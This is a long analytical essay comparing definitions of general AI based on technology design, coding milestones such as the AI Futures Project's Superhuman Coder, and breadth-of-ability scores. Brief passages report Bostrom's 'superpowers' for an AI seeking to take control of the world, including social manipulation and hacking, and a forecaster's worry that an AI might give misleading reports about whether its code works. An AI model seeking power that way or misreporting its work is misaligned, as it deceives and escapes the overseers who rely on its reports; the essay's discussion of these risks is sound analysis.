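Lenat tried EURISKO on technology design and programming, the two halves of what is now the design definition. In technology design, it came up with a simple three-dimensional circuit component that computes two logical functions at once, after a Stanford professor, James Gibbons, told the team to work at a higher level than individual charge carriers. It did worse at programming. It found a way to speed up a basic equality test in Lisp, the language it was written in, and exposed a small bug in the Lisp system in the process, but most of its changes to its own code were useless or harmful. Lenat concluded that large programs are so delicately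 balanced that a random change nearly always breaks something. One odd change is less likely to ruin a fleet design.

For forty years, outsiders could do little to check these accounts, because Lenat kept the code to himself. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how enthusiasts found the code in a Stanford archive after his death. One of them has since got EURISKO running with almost no changes.

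EURISKO was decent evidence in 1986 that a program could find designs that experienced people had missed. It was much weaker evidence about engineering in general, where tests are slower and nobody has written down all the rules.

### A million times faster

Drexler's argument also relied on speed. Electronic signals travel and switch far faster than nerve signals, and he estimated that a machine organised like a brain but made of much faster parts could think about a million times as fast. In ten seconds it would do 10 million seconds of thinking, which is about 347 eight-hour working days, or sixteen months for an engineer who takes weekends off.

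Such a machine would do a good engineer's work in less time, without needing to be cleverer. A designer that could finish a year's work almost immediately would be superhuman by most people's standards.

Drexler acknowledged that designers need experiments as well as thought. Suppose a project takes a person 347 days of thought and another 100 days of waiting for test results. The fast machine would do the thinking in ten seconds but still wait 100 days for the results, so it would finish the project only about four and a half times as fast as the person. Making it think a billion times faster would save less than ten more seconds.

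His answer was that molecular assemblers could build experimental apparatus quickly, and that very small apparatus also runs quickly, so experiments would speed up along with thought. This is a reasonable answer for experiments on molecules, but less so for testing a drug whose side effects take years to appear or a bridge that has to survive a few winters.

It also assumes that the assemblers already exist. People must first invent them in ordinary laboratories, working at ordinary speed. Drexler's recent article *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* concedes that "the chain of required developments remains long", from protein engineering through several more generations of materials and devices. He still expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to determine how fast the work proceeds.

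### From designs to power

A design has no effect until somebody builds and uses what it describes. Drexler now writes about "general implementation capacity", people's ability to achieve broad goals with complicated systems. His essay *The Platform* divides this work into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation. The design definition covers the first stage and perhaps part of the second. A country with excellent designers but no factories would not be very powerful, at least until it could use its designs to acquire factories.

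People who make the argument today often skip the later stages. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026), an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, quotes a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra expects a huge population of superhuman AI agents to invent technology radically faster than people could, and to reach molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two. Denain and Ho want people to think harder about what it takes to build such things. Their example is the Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that captures its energy.

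A more basic objection is that better thinking may not bring much more power. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that people dominate the planet because of a fairly small advantage in mental ability over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, replies that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligent machine and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asks whether the gap between an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison.

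Davis's point is a stronger objection to definitions based on intelligence than to the design definition. A very intelligent machine might be like an elephant, powerful in some ways but unable to build anything. The design definition has the advantage of excluding such a machine, because it requires the system to be good at creating technology.

### Four later versions

Several later writers have adopted some form of Drexler's idea, but they differ on how capable the AI has to be and whether it has to be a single system.

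Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Intelligence amplification means the AI improving its own intelligence, so this and technology research come closest to the two halves of the design definition. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. The AI need not start with all six, because strength in one could let it develop the others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might build itself social skills.

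*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) replaces the machine that thinks like a fast engineer with "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing collection of systems that each perform tasks for people. One of these services develops new ones. The collection could eventually perform nearly every task at a superintelligent level, including AI research, without containing any single agent that can do them all.

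Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, defines PASTA, the Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, as AI that can take over essentially "all of the human activities" that drive progress in science and technology. It can be one system or many. He imagines separate AIs that write papers, criticise blueprints or judge whether an idea is original, with "manager" AIs to share out the work. Human-level skill is enough, because PASTA systems could copy themselves and the copies could find ways to make more. The definition doesn't specify how much faster progress must become. It is also strict, since a system that automated everything except one slow laboratory procedure would not qualify, and such a system might have much less effect than one that automated everything.

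Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "STEM-level AGI" for AGI with the basic mental machinery for "par-human reasoning about all the hard sciences" (*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, 2023). Such a system might still be bad at physics because it had never studied the subject, as many clever people are. The definition requires only human-level reasoning, but in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger expects such systems to surpass people immediately or very soon after reaching that level. He argues that people can barely multiply small numbers in their heads and that evolution never selected them for science, whereas engineers can optimise a machine for science and give it more computing power. He also cites Go programs, which went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within a year.

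| Version | Abilities required | Must it be superhuman? | Must one system have them all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's technical AI, 1986 | Engineering and scientific discovery | No, but he expected enormous speed | Not specified |
| Bostrom's superpowers, 2014 | Any of six, including technology research | Yes, compared with the rest of civilisation | No, but one AI could use a first ability to gain the rest |
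| Drexler's AI services, 2019 | Nearly all tasks, including making new services | Eventually | No |
| Karnofsky's PASTA, 2021 | Everything people do to advance science and technology | No | No |
| Bensinger's STEM-level AGI, 2023 | Reasoning about all the hard sciences | No, but he expects it very soon afterwards | Yes |

None of the five quite matches the design definition. Only Bostrom requires superhuman ability from the start, and he is listing ways to gain power rather than defining general AI. Karnofsky's reasoning, like Solomonoff's about copied machines, suggests that a system need not outperform an individual human engineer, because enough copies of an ordinary competent engineer might well outperform the whole profession. The argument from technological power therefore supports a superhuman standard for the whole operation, but not clearly for each system in it.

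The argument also gives little reason to call such a system "general". Karnofsky introduced PASTA partly to escape the "unnecessary baggage" of debates about AGI, and he thinks something narrower than AGI could make this the most important century in history. An ability can be hugely important without being general, as nuclear weapons show. To conclude that an important system is also general, we need a further premise like Chalmers's, that the system can learn the skills it lacks or build something that has them. Whether that premise is true depends largely on how design ability works, and Drexler and Bensinger disagree about that.

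### Separate services or one general reasoner

Engineering firms divide their work among people who couldn't do the whole job alone. One person writes down what the client needs, another sketches a layout, and others calculate stresses or check the drawings. Drexler's 2019 report argues that AI can divide the work the same way. The report breaks high-level design into distinct subtasks, none of which needs an agent with goals of its own, and treats human oversight as a source of value rather than a delay. Drexler summarizes this view in his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*: "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity."

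On this view, the generality belongs to the process that develops new services. If a customer wants something no existing service can do, the development services make one that can. Drexler distinguishes learning from competence, though people tend to call both "intelligence". A system can be extremely competent at designing turbines without being able to learn anything else, so long as another system can do the learning.

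The rival account owes most to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people have learned to do calculus, smelt iron and land probes on Mars. Evolution didn't select our ancestors for any of these abilities. If each one required its own mental machinery, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for one species to acquire all of it at once. The more natural explanation is that tasks that look very different share many underlying problems, such as modelling an unfamiliar system and planning over many steps, and that human brains got better at solving those problems.

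If so, ability in one field is often close to ability in another. A driving program that works for blue cars needs almost nothing more to work for red ones. People who know little about how thinking works tend to notice the differences between jobs and miss what they have in common. Yudkowsky's account doesn't imply that every skill is general; chess and Go are obvious exceptions. A machine could also be a brilliant engineer and know very little about people at a given moment, but Yudkowsky claims it could probably learn.

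Bensinger applies this to science. He accepts that a narrow system could in principle match clever people across all the work in one hard science, but he strongly expects general reasoners to get there first, as they did in evolution. He also thinks being able to work in all the sciences at once is far more valuable than the sum of the separate abilities. For example, someone designing a heart implant has to trade battery life against size, and size against what surgeons can fit, so a specialist who considers only the battery will make the wrong trade.

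The argument from evolution is weaker for machines than for animals. Evolution could not have given our ancestors a separate chemistry organ, because chemistry didn't help anyone survive. An AI company can buy chemistry data and train a system on little else. AlphaFold shows how well such specialized training can work. But it performs one task within biology, and Bensinger's claim is about all the work scientists in a field do, including deciding which protein to study and how to interpret a surprising result.

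Lenat ran into the same difficulty before he built EURISKO. Johnson describes an earlier program called Beings, made up of about a hundred small experts with names like Psychologist and Loop Expert. Each posted requests for help, and whichever expert recognised a request would answer it. This division of labour worked, and together the experts wrote a well-known AI program from a colleague's doctoral thesis. But they could do nothing else, because Lenat had given each one only the facts it needed for that job.

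Drexler answers that limiting what a service is for doesn't require limiting what it knows. His example is translation, which improves when the system knows a lot about the world. That seems right, but it concedes a good deal, because a service with broad knowledge and the skill to use it begins to look like a general reasoner assigned a narrow task. Much of the remaining disagreement is then about goals and control, specifically whether such systems will act as agents with plans of their own. That question matters a great deal for safety, but less for whether the systems can design technology such as turbines.

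An AI might also fall between the two accounts, with no deep general method of reasoning but enough programming skill to write itself a specialised system for each new field with little effort. People can't grow a new brain region for organic chemistry. Programming would then be the source of the AI's generality, which is the most favourable case for the design definition.

The answer affects which systems meet the definition. If design ability needs a general reasoner, a system that meets the definition can probably also learn law and diplomacy, so it hardly matters whether one defines general AI by design ability or by breadth. If separate services are enough, a company's collection of tools might meet the definition even if none of them could write a good letter of condolence, and one would have to decide whether the people assigning the work count as part of the system.

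Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whom Bensinger quotes, said in 2021 that "good" versions of computer programming and theorem proving were "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already". This prediction makes the general-reasoner view easier to test than most views about AGI, because an AI that programmed superbly for years while remaining poor at most other intellectual work would be strong evidence against it. But Soares gave no measure of "good", so anyone defending the prediction can reply that the programming isn't good enough yet.

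## Treating the automation of programmers as the milestone

Unlike Soares, some forecasters specify in detail how good AI must be at programming, and make reaching that level, rather than general AI, the first event they try to predict. The AI Futures Project provides the fullest example in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group "basically abandon[s] the term" AGI, except as a loose label, and forecasts a series of narrower milestones that starts with the automation of coding.

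The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. It describes month by month how OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates its coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. The group needed a definite event for the first step in the forecasts behind the scenario, and called it the Superhuman Coder.

### The Superhuman Coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a Superhuman Coder (SC) as an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Specifically, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run "30x as many agents as they have human research engineers", and these agents must, on average, complete the coding tasks involved in AI research at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer.

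A company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 agents, each able to do in one day a job that takes the company's best engineer 30 working days. Together, the agents would do the work of 180,000 people as good as that engineer, or 900 for every engineer on the payroll.

The 5% clause limits the computing power the AI can use, but only as a share of a total that keeps growing. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, expected OpenBrain to own the equivalent of ten million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027, enough to run about 200,000 copies of an automated researcher on 5% of them. A company with a tenth as many chips could run only 20,000 copies on the same share. The same AI could therefore fail the definition one year and meet it the next because its owner had bought more chips.

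The required number of agents depends on the number of research engineers in Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, but on the number of researchers in the *Takeoff Forecast* version. The two versions would require quite different numbers of agents at a company with many more of one group than the other.

Speed means the time taken to finish a task. An agent that writes code 30 times as fast as a person doesn't qualify if it spends most of its time on dead ends, though a slower one that rarely makes a mistake might. The words "on average" allow the agents to be slow at some tasks, but the definition doesn't explain how to include a task that an agent never finishes in the average.

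The best engineer is a demanding standard, and Lifland and Jurkovic make it stricter by including tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise. The engineer who is best at making code run quickly on a company's chips may know little about its data pipelines, but the AI has to keep up with the specialists in both.

The last clause limits the work to coding for AI research, which includes carrying out experiments but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first. Skill at those things is called research taste, and the definition doesn't require any. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first SC would have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company. *Takeoff Forecast* uses a lower level, the 25th percentile, in its calculations. The definition also leaves out software unrelated to AI research, such as the software in a pacemaker or a bank.

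This definition is more specific than the phrase "superhuman at programming" about the people, tasks, time and cost. It is less specific about human help than about these, because people still choose the experiments and the definition doesn't limit how much they may explain along the way.

### The Automated Coder

In December 2025 the group changed its main milestone to the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. More exactly, if someone took the AI back to the date of the forecast and ran it on 5% of the company's computing power, it would be as productive by itself as the company's human coders working without AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company with an AC "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for software engineering.

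The choice is between two losses, and the company may want neither. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that people would still be useful after the milestone. The milestone comes when the company could do without them, which may be well before they start getting in the way.

An Automated Coder must also cover the whole range of coding work. Suppose an AI writes 95% of a company's code brilliantly but cannot do the other 5%, which includes something essential. Without its engineers, the company could not finish any project, whereas losing the AI would only slow it down. If the company had to choose, it should keep the engineers, so the AI is not an Automated Coder.

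Taken literally, the choice could give the wrong answer, because engineers who have relied on AI for years may be bad at working without it. Their employer might then refuse to give up the AI long before it could do the whole job. Lifland therefore assumes that the engineers in the comparison face no such disruption, which makes the definition cleaner but harder to test. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland while working at METR, said that METR was struggling to measure how much AI helps with coding because hardly anyone would agree to work without it.

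The group regards the AC as the weaker milestone because it only has to match the existing workforce, while an SC has to match a workforce in which every engineer has been copied 30 times and sped up 30 times. Filan at first thought, as many readers probably do, that 30 fast copies of the AI were needed to equal each engineer, which would make the SC the easier of the two.

The AI Futures Project calls the SC only "somewhat stronger", despite the factor of 900. One reason is that an AI able to do every coding task would probably already be much better than people at most of them. Another is that running costs fall quickly. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the time needed to get from an AI with human cost and speed to one that met the SC's requirements. At the 2024 rate of progress, Lifland's median was about seven months and Jurkovic's about six, although their ranges extended to four and three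 years respectively.

An AC that barely qualified would match one company's coders working without their AI tools. That would be remarkable, but it would be generous to call it superhuman, while the SC is superhuman by a wide margin.

### The rungs above

Above coding, the group defines four further milestones. These are the versions in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model:

| Milestone | Work it covers | How good it must be |
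|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | All AI software research, including coding | As good as the company's researchers would be if each had the best one's research taste |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | The same | Above the best researcher by twice the best researcher's lead over the median |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as good as the top human experts |
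| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Above the best people by twice their lead over the median professional |

"Twice" the lead is a very large gap because the 2025 version by Kokotajlo and Lifland measures the lead on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, an AI with twice that lead over the best researcher does work worth sixteen times the best researcher's.

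TED-AI has a more concrete test. If the system were taken back to the date of the forecast and given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it would have to be able to completely automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It wouldn't need to do them all at once, but it would have to be able to do any 10% of those jobs using half of the country's AI computing power.

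The forecasters use "AGI" to mean TED-AI when they plot their predictions. By that definition, an AI that replaced every programmer at OpenAI or Anthropic would still be several steps short of general AI. A coding milestone is therefore a weak basis for the programming half of the design definition if that half is meant to define "general". The forecasters chose coding because of what they expect to come after it.

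Technology design appears late in the sequence of milestones. The SC, AC, SAR and SIAR are all about AI software, so a system could be vastly better than any person at AI research without ever having designed a pump. TED-AI is the first milestone that requires designing physical things, because engineering is cognitive work. Even then, a system can fail at 5% of remote jobs and still qualify, and turbine designers are such a small share of the workforce that it could qualify without being able to do their job. A system that meets the design definition would have to be at least an SC or something similar, and also an excellent engineer, and no milestone matches that combination.

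The model also gives little help in estimating when such a system might arrive. The group calls its translation from AI research ability to general ability "very rough", and the model leaves out the automation of hardware research. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because a company can use a better algorithm in its next training run almost immediately, whereas a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. In December 2025 the model gave a 43% chance of getting from an AC to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised this to 60% by judgement, partly because AI might by then also be speeding up hardware research and chip production.

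### Reasons to start with coding

Lifland's main reason for treating the automation of programmers as the milestone is that automating AI research could make AI improve very rapidly, through the recursive self-improvement that Good and Solomonoff anticipated. Watching the part of AI research that machines will take over first could help show when that might begin.

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the research into selecting experiments and implementing them. Implementation should be easier to automate because companies have huge amounts of code to train on, and computers can quickly grade practice tasks. Nobody has a similarly quick way to find out whether a piece of research contributes much to its field.

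This difference is smaller than it seems, because much of an engineer's work is also hard to check. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of writing secure, clean code that does what the scientist in charge of the project intended. They suggest that a training method that produces a coder who can do this might also work for research, "with a bit of extra tinkering".

AI companies also have practical reasons to automate their own engineers early. A company can use a new model internally before selling it, and its staff can judge the results better than most customers can. Coding tools are also profitable. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning money at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

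Then there is the effect on everything that follows. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that an SC would make the coding part of AI research about 100 times as fast, but AI software progress as a whole only about five times as fast. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and work out what the results meant. The estimate multiplies five guesses:

| Effect of cheap, fast coding | Factor |
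|---|---|
| Concentrating computing power on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Redesigning experiments to be smaller | 1.2 to 2 |
| Catching bugs early and stopping failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8 to 1 |

The first and largest factor depends on how quickly the team can write code. A company might normally give its best team a fifth of its computing power. Giving that team all of it would speed the project up only about 1.5 times, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote the next piece of code. With almost instant coding, the team could start a new experiment as soon as the last one ended and use the whole fivefold increase.

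The five factors combine to 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded down to 5 and called a guess. The same method gave a factor of 417 for the next milestone, the SAR. They didn't believe that figure and used 25 instead, based largely on small surveys of AI researchers, one of which had eight respondents. The method's result for the SAR was about 17 times the figure they adopted, which is a good reason to be cautious about the 5.8 as well.

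Coding alone does seem to give only a limited speedup, though. Lifland told AXRP that in the group's newer model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up AI software research only about fifteenfold if research taste and computing power stayed the same. To go faster than that, a company needs better experiments. If its AI's research taste becomes five times as good, the company learns five times as much from the same computers.

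Research taste therefore determines most of what happens after the coding milestone. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's model, as of December 2025, improvements in taste alone don't produce a runaway process, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter. So in this model, automating programmers has a serious possibility of leading quickly to superintelligence, but that is not the median result without more computing power.

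### How close coding is to research

The case for a coding milestone is stronger if a system that reaches it can nearly do the rest of AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one. This might happen if great engineers and great scientists plan their work and notice that they are stuck in much the same way, and differ mainly in what they know. Yudkowsky's account of general reasoning suggests something like this.

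They gave a 55% chance that the SC would fall short because nobody had trained it on the right tasks. Engineers would then have to build new training exercises, such as predicting an experiment's result before running it or managing a team of coding agents. They gave the remaining 30% to a deeper obstacle that would need new science. For example, an AI might need far more examples than a person to learn anything, which would matter much more in research than in engineering. If the SC was not already a SAR, they thought people working without AI would need about four years to close the gap, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years.

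Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the gap is small. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. One of the forecasters took this as a sign that human-level coding was nearer too. But one would expect AI to do best on verifiable tasks, and a researcher's hardest choices are often about questions whose answers nobody will know for a year. Research taste also might not be the last skill AI acquires, in which case the ladder lists the skills in the wrong order.

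### Criticisms and replies

The most detailed criticism of the 2025 work was about its mathematics. In one version of the forecast, an AI's time horizon doubled in 4.5 months at first, and each later doubling took 10% less time. Those times form a geometric series:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028, whatever its initial length. Critics objected that an AI that could initially do only a few billionths of a second of human work would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day. The definition of the milestone also has little effect on its date. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder (SC) needed a time horizon of 1.5 working months and Lifland thought it needed ten years, 80 times as long, but the curve reaches the two thresholds less than eight months apart.

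Lifland has conceded much of this. He told AXRP that the 10% figure was crude and that the original model included no uncertainty about it. He still defends the curve's general shape, arguing that an AI that outperforms people at coding tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite time horizon, so the curve must reach infinity at some point if such an AI is possible. That is a reasonable argument for some curve of this kind, but it doesn't establish when the curve goes up. Lifland accepts that the timing currently rests on intuition and calls this "an unavoidable problem" until forecasters find a trend that more of them trust.

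Other faults were plain mistakes. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note about a bug in the code that estimated how much AI would speed up research before the SC arrived. In their example, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1 now and 8.5 at the milestone. The factor halfway there should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The bug brought the median date forward by about nine months.

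The old model also assumed, like Solomonoff's equations, that ideas don't get harder to find. The AI Futures Project says it had not noticed this assumption. Correcting it and the estimates of early speedups moved the milestone's predicted date back by about two years, and the full set of revisions delayed it by three to five years.

These errors made the forecast less reliable but did not affect the definition. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, the forecasting firm FutureSearch raises a different objection, about what coding work includes. It argues that the group underrated the difficulty of working in a team. The SC's definition leaves research priorities to people, but the agents still have decisions to make even when the instruction is as narrow as "Optimize this kernel", meaning to speed up one small program. They must choose which approach to try first, divide the work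 among themselves and combine the results. FutureSearch allowed 14.7 months for unforeseen difficulties of this sort, compared with an average of 4.3 months for Lifland and Jurkovic.

Strictly speaking, the definition already covers this, because agents that coordinated badly wouldn't finish tasks at the required speed. The complaint is still a useful warning about evidence, because a test that gives one agent one task at a time would not show whether 6,000 of them could work together.

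In the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update, one of the forecasters also suggested that "epistemics and alignment" might be what delays the AC. An AI could have all the technical skill it needed and still give misleading reports about whether its code worked, in which case the company would have to keep engineers to check its work. Reaching the AC therefore depends partly on whether a company can trust its AI, which a score on a set of programming problems doesn't measure.

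## Defining general AI by breadth of ability instead

Many people take "general" to mean having a wide range of abilities. They would not call an AI generally intelligent if it could replace all of a company's programmers but couldn't remember what anyone told it the day before. On this view, being superhuman at programming and technology design doesn't make up for being incompetent in several other fields.

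The best case for this view is that abilities go together much more reliably in people than in machines. A machine's brilliance in one field is therefore weak evidence about its other abilities, and we have to test those too. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. An employer who hires a brilliant engineer can expect someone who also follows conversations, learns the way to the canteen and remembers last week's meeting. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but could do none of these things. In the comments under *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, an online post, one reader recalls that people had expected a system with GPT's range of skills to manage everything else people do on a computer, but it made mistakes at very basic things.

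### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this view into a score. It defines AGI as AI with at least the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. To identify these abilities, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of data on how people's results on different mental tests vary together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and those into narrow ones, such as induction. Most major IQ tests now follow it.

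Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, made each worth 10 points and described test tasks for the narrow abilities within them. Under their definition, a system that earns all 100 points is an AGI. Among other things, it has to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation, say which of two musical notes is higher, and pick out the flat pattern that won't fold into a cube. Anyone can grade a system by hand from the descriptions, so two graders may reach different totals.

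Programming isn't one of the ten abilities. The score excludes specialised professional skills, and a well-educated adult may never have written code. It also excludes movement and touch, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

They gave GPT-4, from 2023, a score of 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 57%. Now suppose that somebody turns GPT-5 into a superb programmer. To be generous, give this imaginary system full marks in the five domains that programming uses most, and leave the rest as they were:

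| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Imaginary programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
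| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **67** |

The programmer scores 67%, only ten points more than GPT-5. Even that is too high, because eight of the ten points for working memory are for sounds, images and combinations of different kinds of input, and GPT-5 already had both points for text. If the programmer improved only at handling text, it would score 61%. Becoming the best programmer in the world might therefore add four points. No domain gives extra credit for doing better than a well-educated adult, so the score can't reflect superhuman ability.

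### What the missing memory means

Memory storage is the ability to keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI, and warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have "a form of 'amnesia'". AI companies work around the gap by giving a model a huge amount of text to read at once, such as a whole codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and fails on jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

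If they are right about that, the imaginary programmer may be impossible. Maintaining software for a year involves remembering old decisions and the reasons for them, so a system without lasting memory would do worse than good engineers on long projects. The design definition would then implicitly require memory. If the workarounds turn out to be good enough for year-long projects, the system can be a superhuman programmer, but it becomes harder to see why its lack of built-in memory should count so heavily against it, since people also keep notes.

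Simply adding up the points also hides how bad a zero is. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the domains. Let s stand for each domain's score as a fraction of full marks:

score = (average of s^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering p gives weak domains more influence. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, and at p = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak domains even more. Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1, and replaces a zero with a millionth so that the formula still works. GPT-4's score drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's drops from 58% to 24%. The 58% is one point above GPT-5's published total.

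The imaginary programmer's score drops from 67% to 27% on Fourati's measure. But if a grader gave it 1% of the marks for memory storage instead of none, it would score 41%, and with 30% of those marks it would score 62%. Its ordinary average would rise from 67% to 70% at most. Fourati is right to penalise a missing ability, but the measure makes the result depend far too much on whether a grader awards nothing or almost nothing. In support of the measure, Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning, where versions of the model scored 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

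Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the domains equally is also a choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory of intelligence but gives half the weight to sensing and moving, so a programmer with perfect reasoning and no body could score at most 50%. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) reduce the ten domains to two, roughly reasoning and acquired knowledge. Aguilera Briones credits the approach with drawing on a century of test construction, but separates the theory, which was not written to judge AI, from the later choices of tests and weights. In Aguilera Briones's view, the people who make those choices need to disclose them.

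### Newer models

Hendrycks and colleagues' website has scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but results on individual abilities suggest that later models have filled some of the gaps. On a test of spatial working memory in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect 1.00, compared with 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.26 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On a version that took Gemini 3 Pro about three times as many guesses, the three models got 0.96, 0.48 and 0.27.

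OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. It assesses the model against tests that researchers had already proposed, including ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the test, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

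The second result is impressive, and it isn't a programming result. It also shows how much can depend on a simple aid to memory. To meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, Astra would need to be able to use what it had learned a month earlier, and this result doesn't show whether it could.

It is also unclear how consistently models answer simple questions. In November 2026 Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam. According to Levytam (2026), in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*, it tests whether models answer simple questions consistently when someone repeats or slightly rewords them. People who define AGI by breadth care about such questions because most adults find them easy.

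### Performance and generality on a grid

A single score mixes up how many things a system can do with how well it does them. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the two in the 2023 scale whose top level is "superhuman". Their grid has a row for each level of performance, and columns for narrow and general systems. Performance is relative to adults who have the skill in question. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* reproduces the grid. Leaving out the bottom level, "no AI", it looked roughly like this in 2023:

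| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile or above | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile or above | Image generators | None yet |
| 2. Competent | Median or above | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 1. Emerging | Around that of an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |

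An AI with superhuman programming ability belongs in the top row of the narrow column, next to AlphaFold. It also gets a separate rating as a general system, which depends on everything else it can do and might be no higher than "emerging". Writing even better code would change neither rating.

The grid clearly shows what the design definition leaves out, but it has no column between "narrow" and "general" for an ability as wide as programming and technology design. Those fields together include millions of different tasks, whereas AlphaFold performs one. Morris and colleagues also didn't list the tasks a general system must be able to do. Google DeepMind tried to fill that gap in 2026 with the ten cognitive abilities that Burnell and colleagues proposed.

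Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, set their threshold for AGI at the "competent" level in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), meaning a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are, and to arrive when the weak areas reach the median human level. An AI that programs better than anyone but falls below the median person at most other mental work isn't an AGI on their definition.

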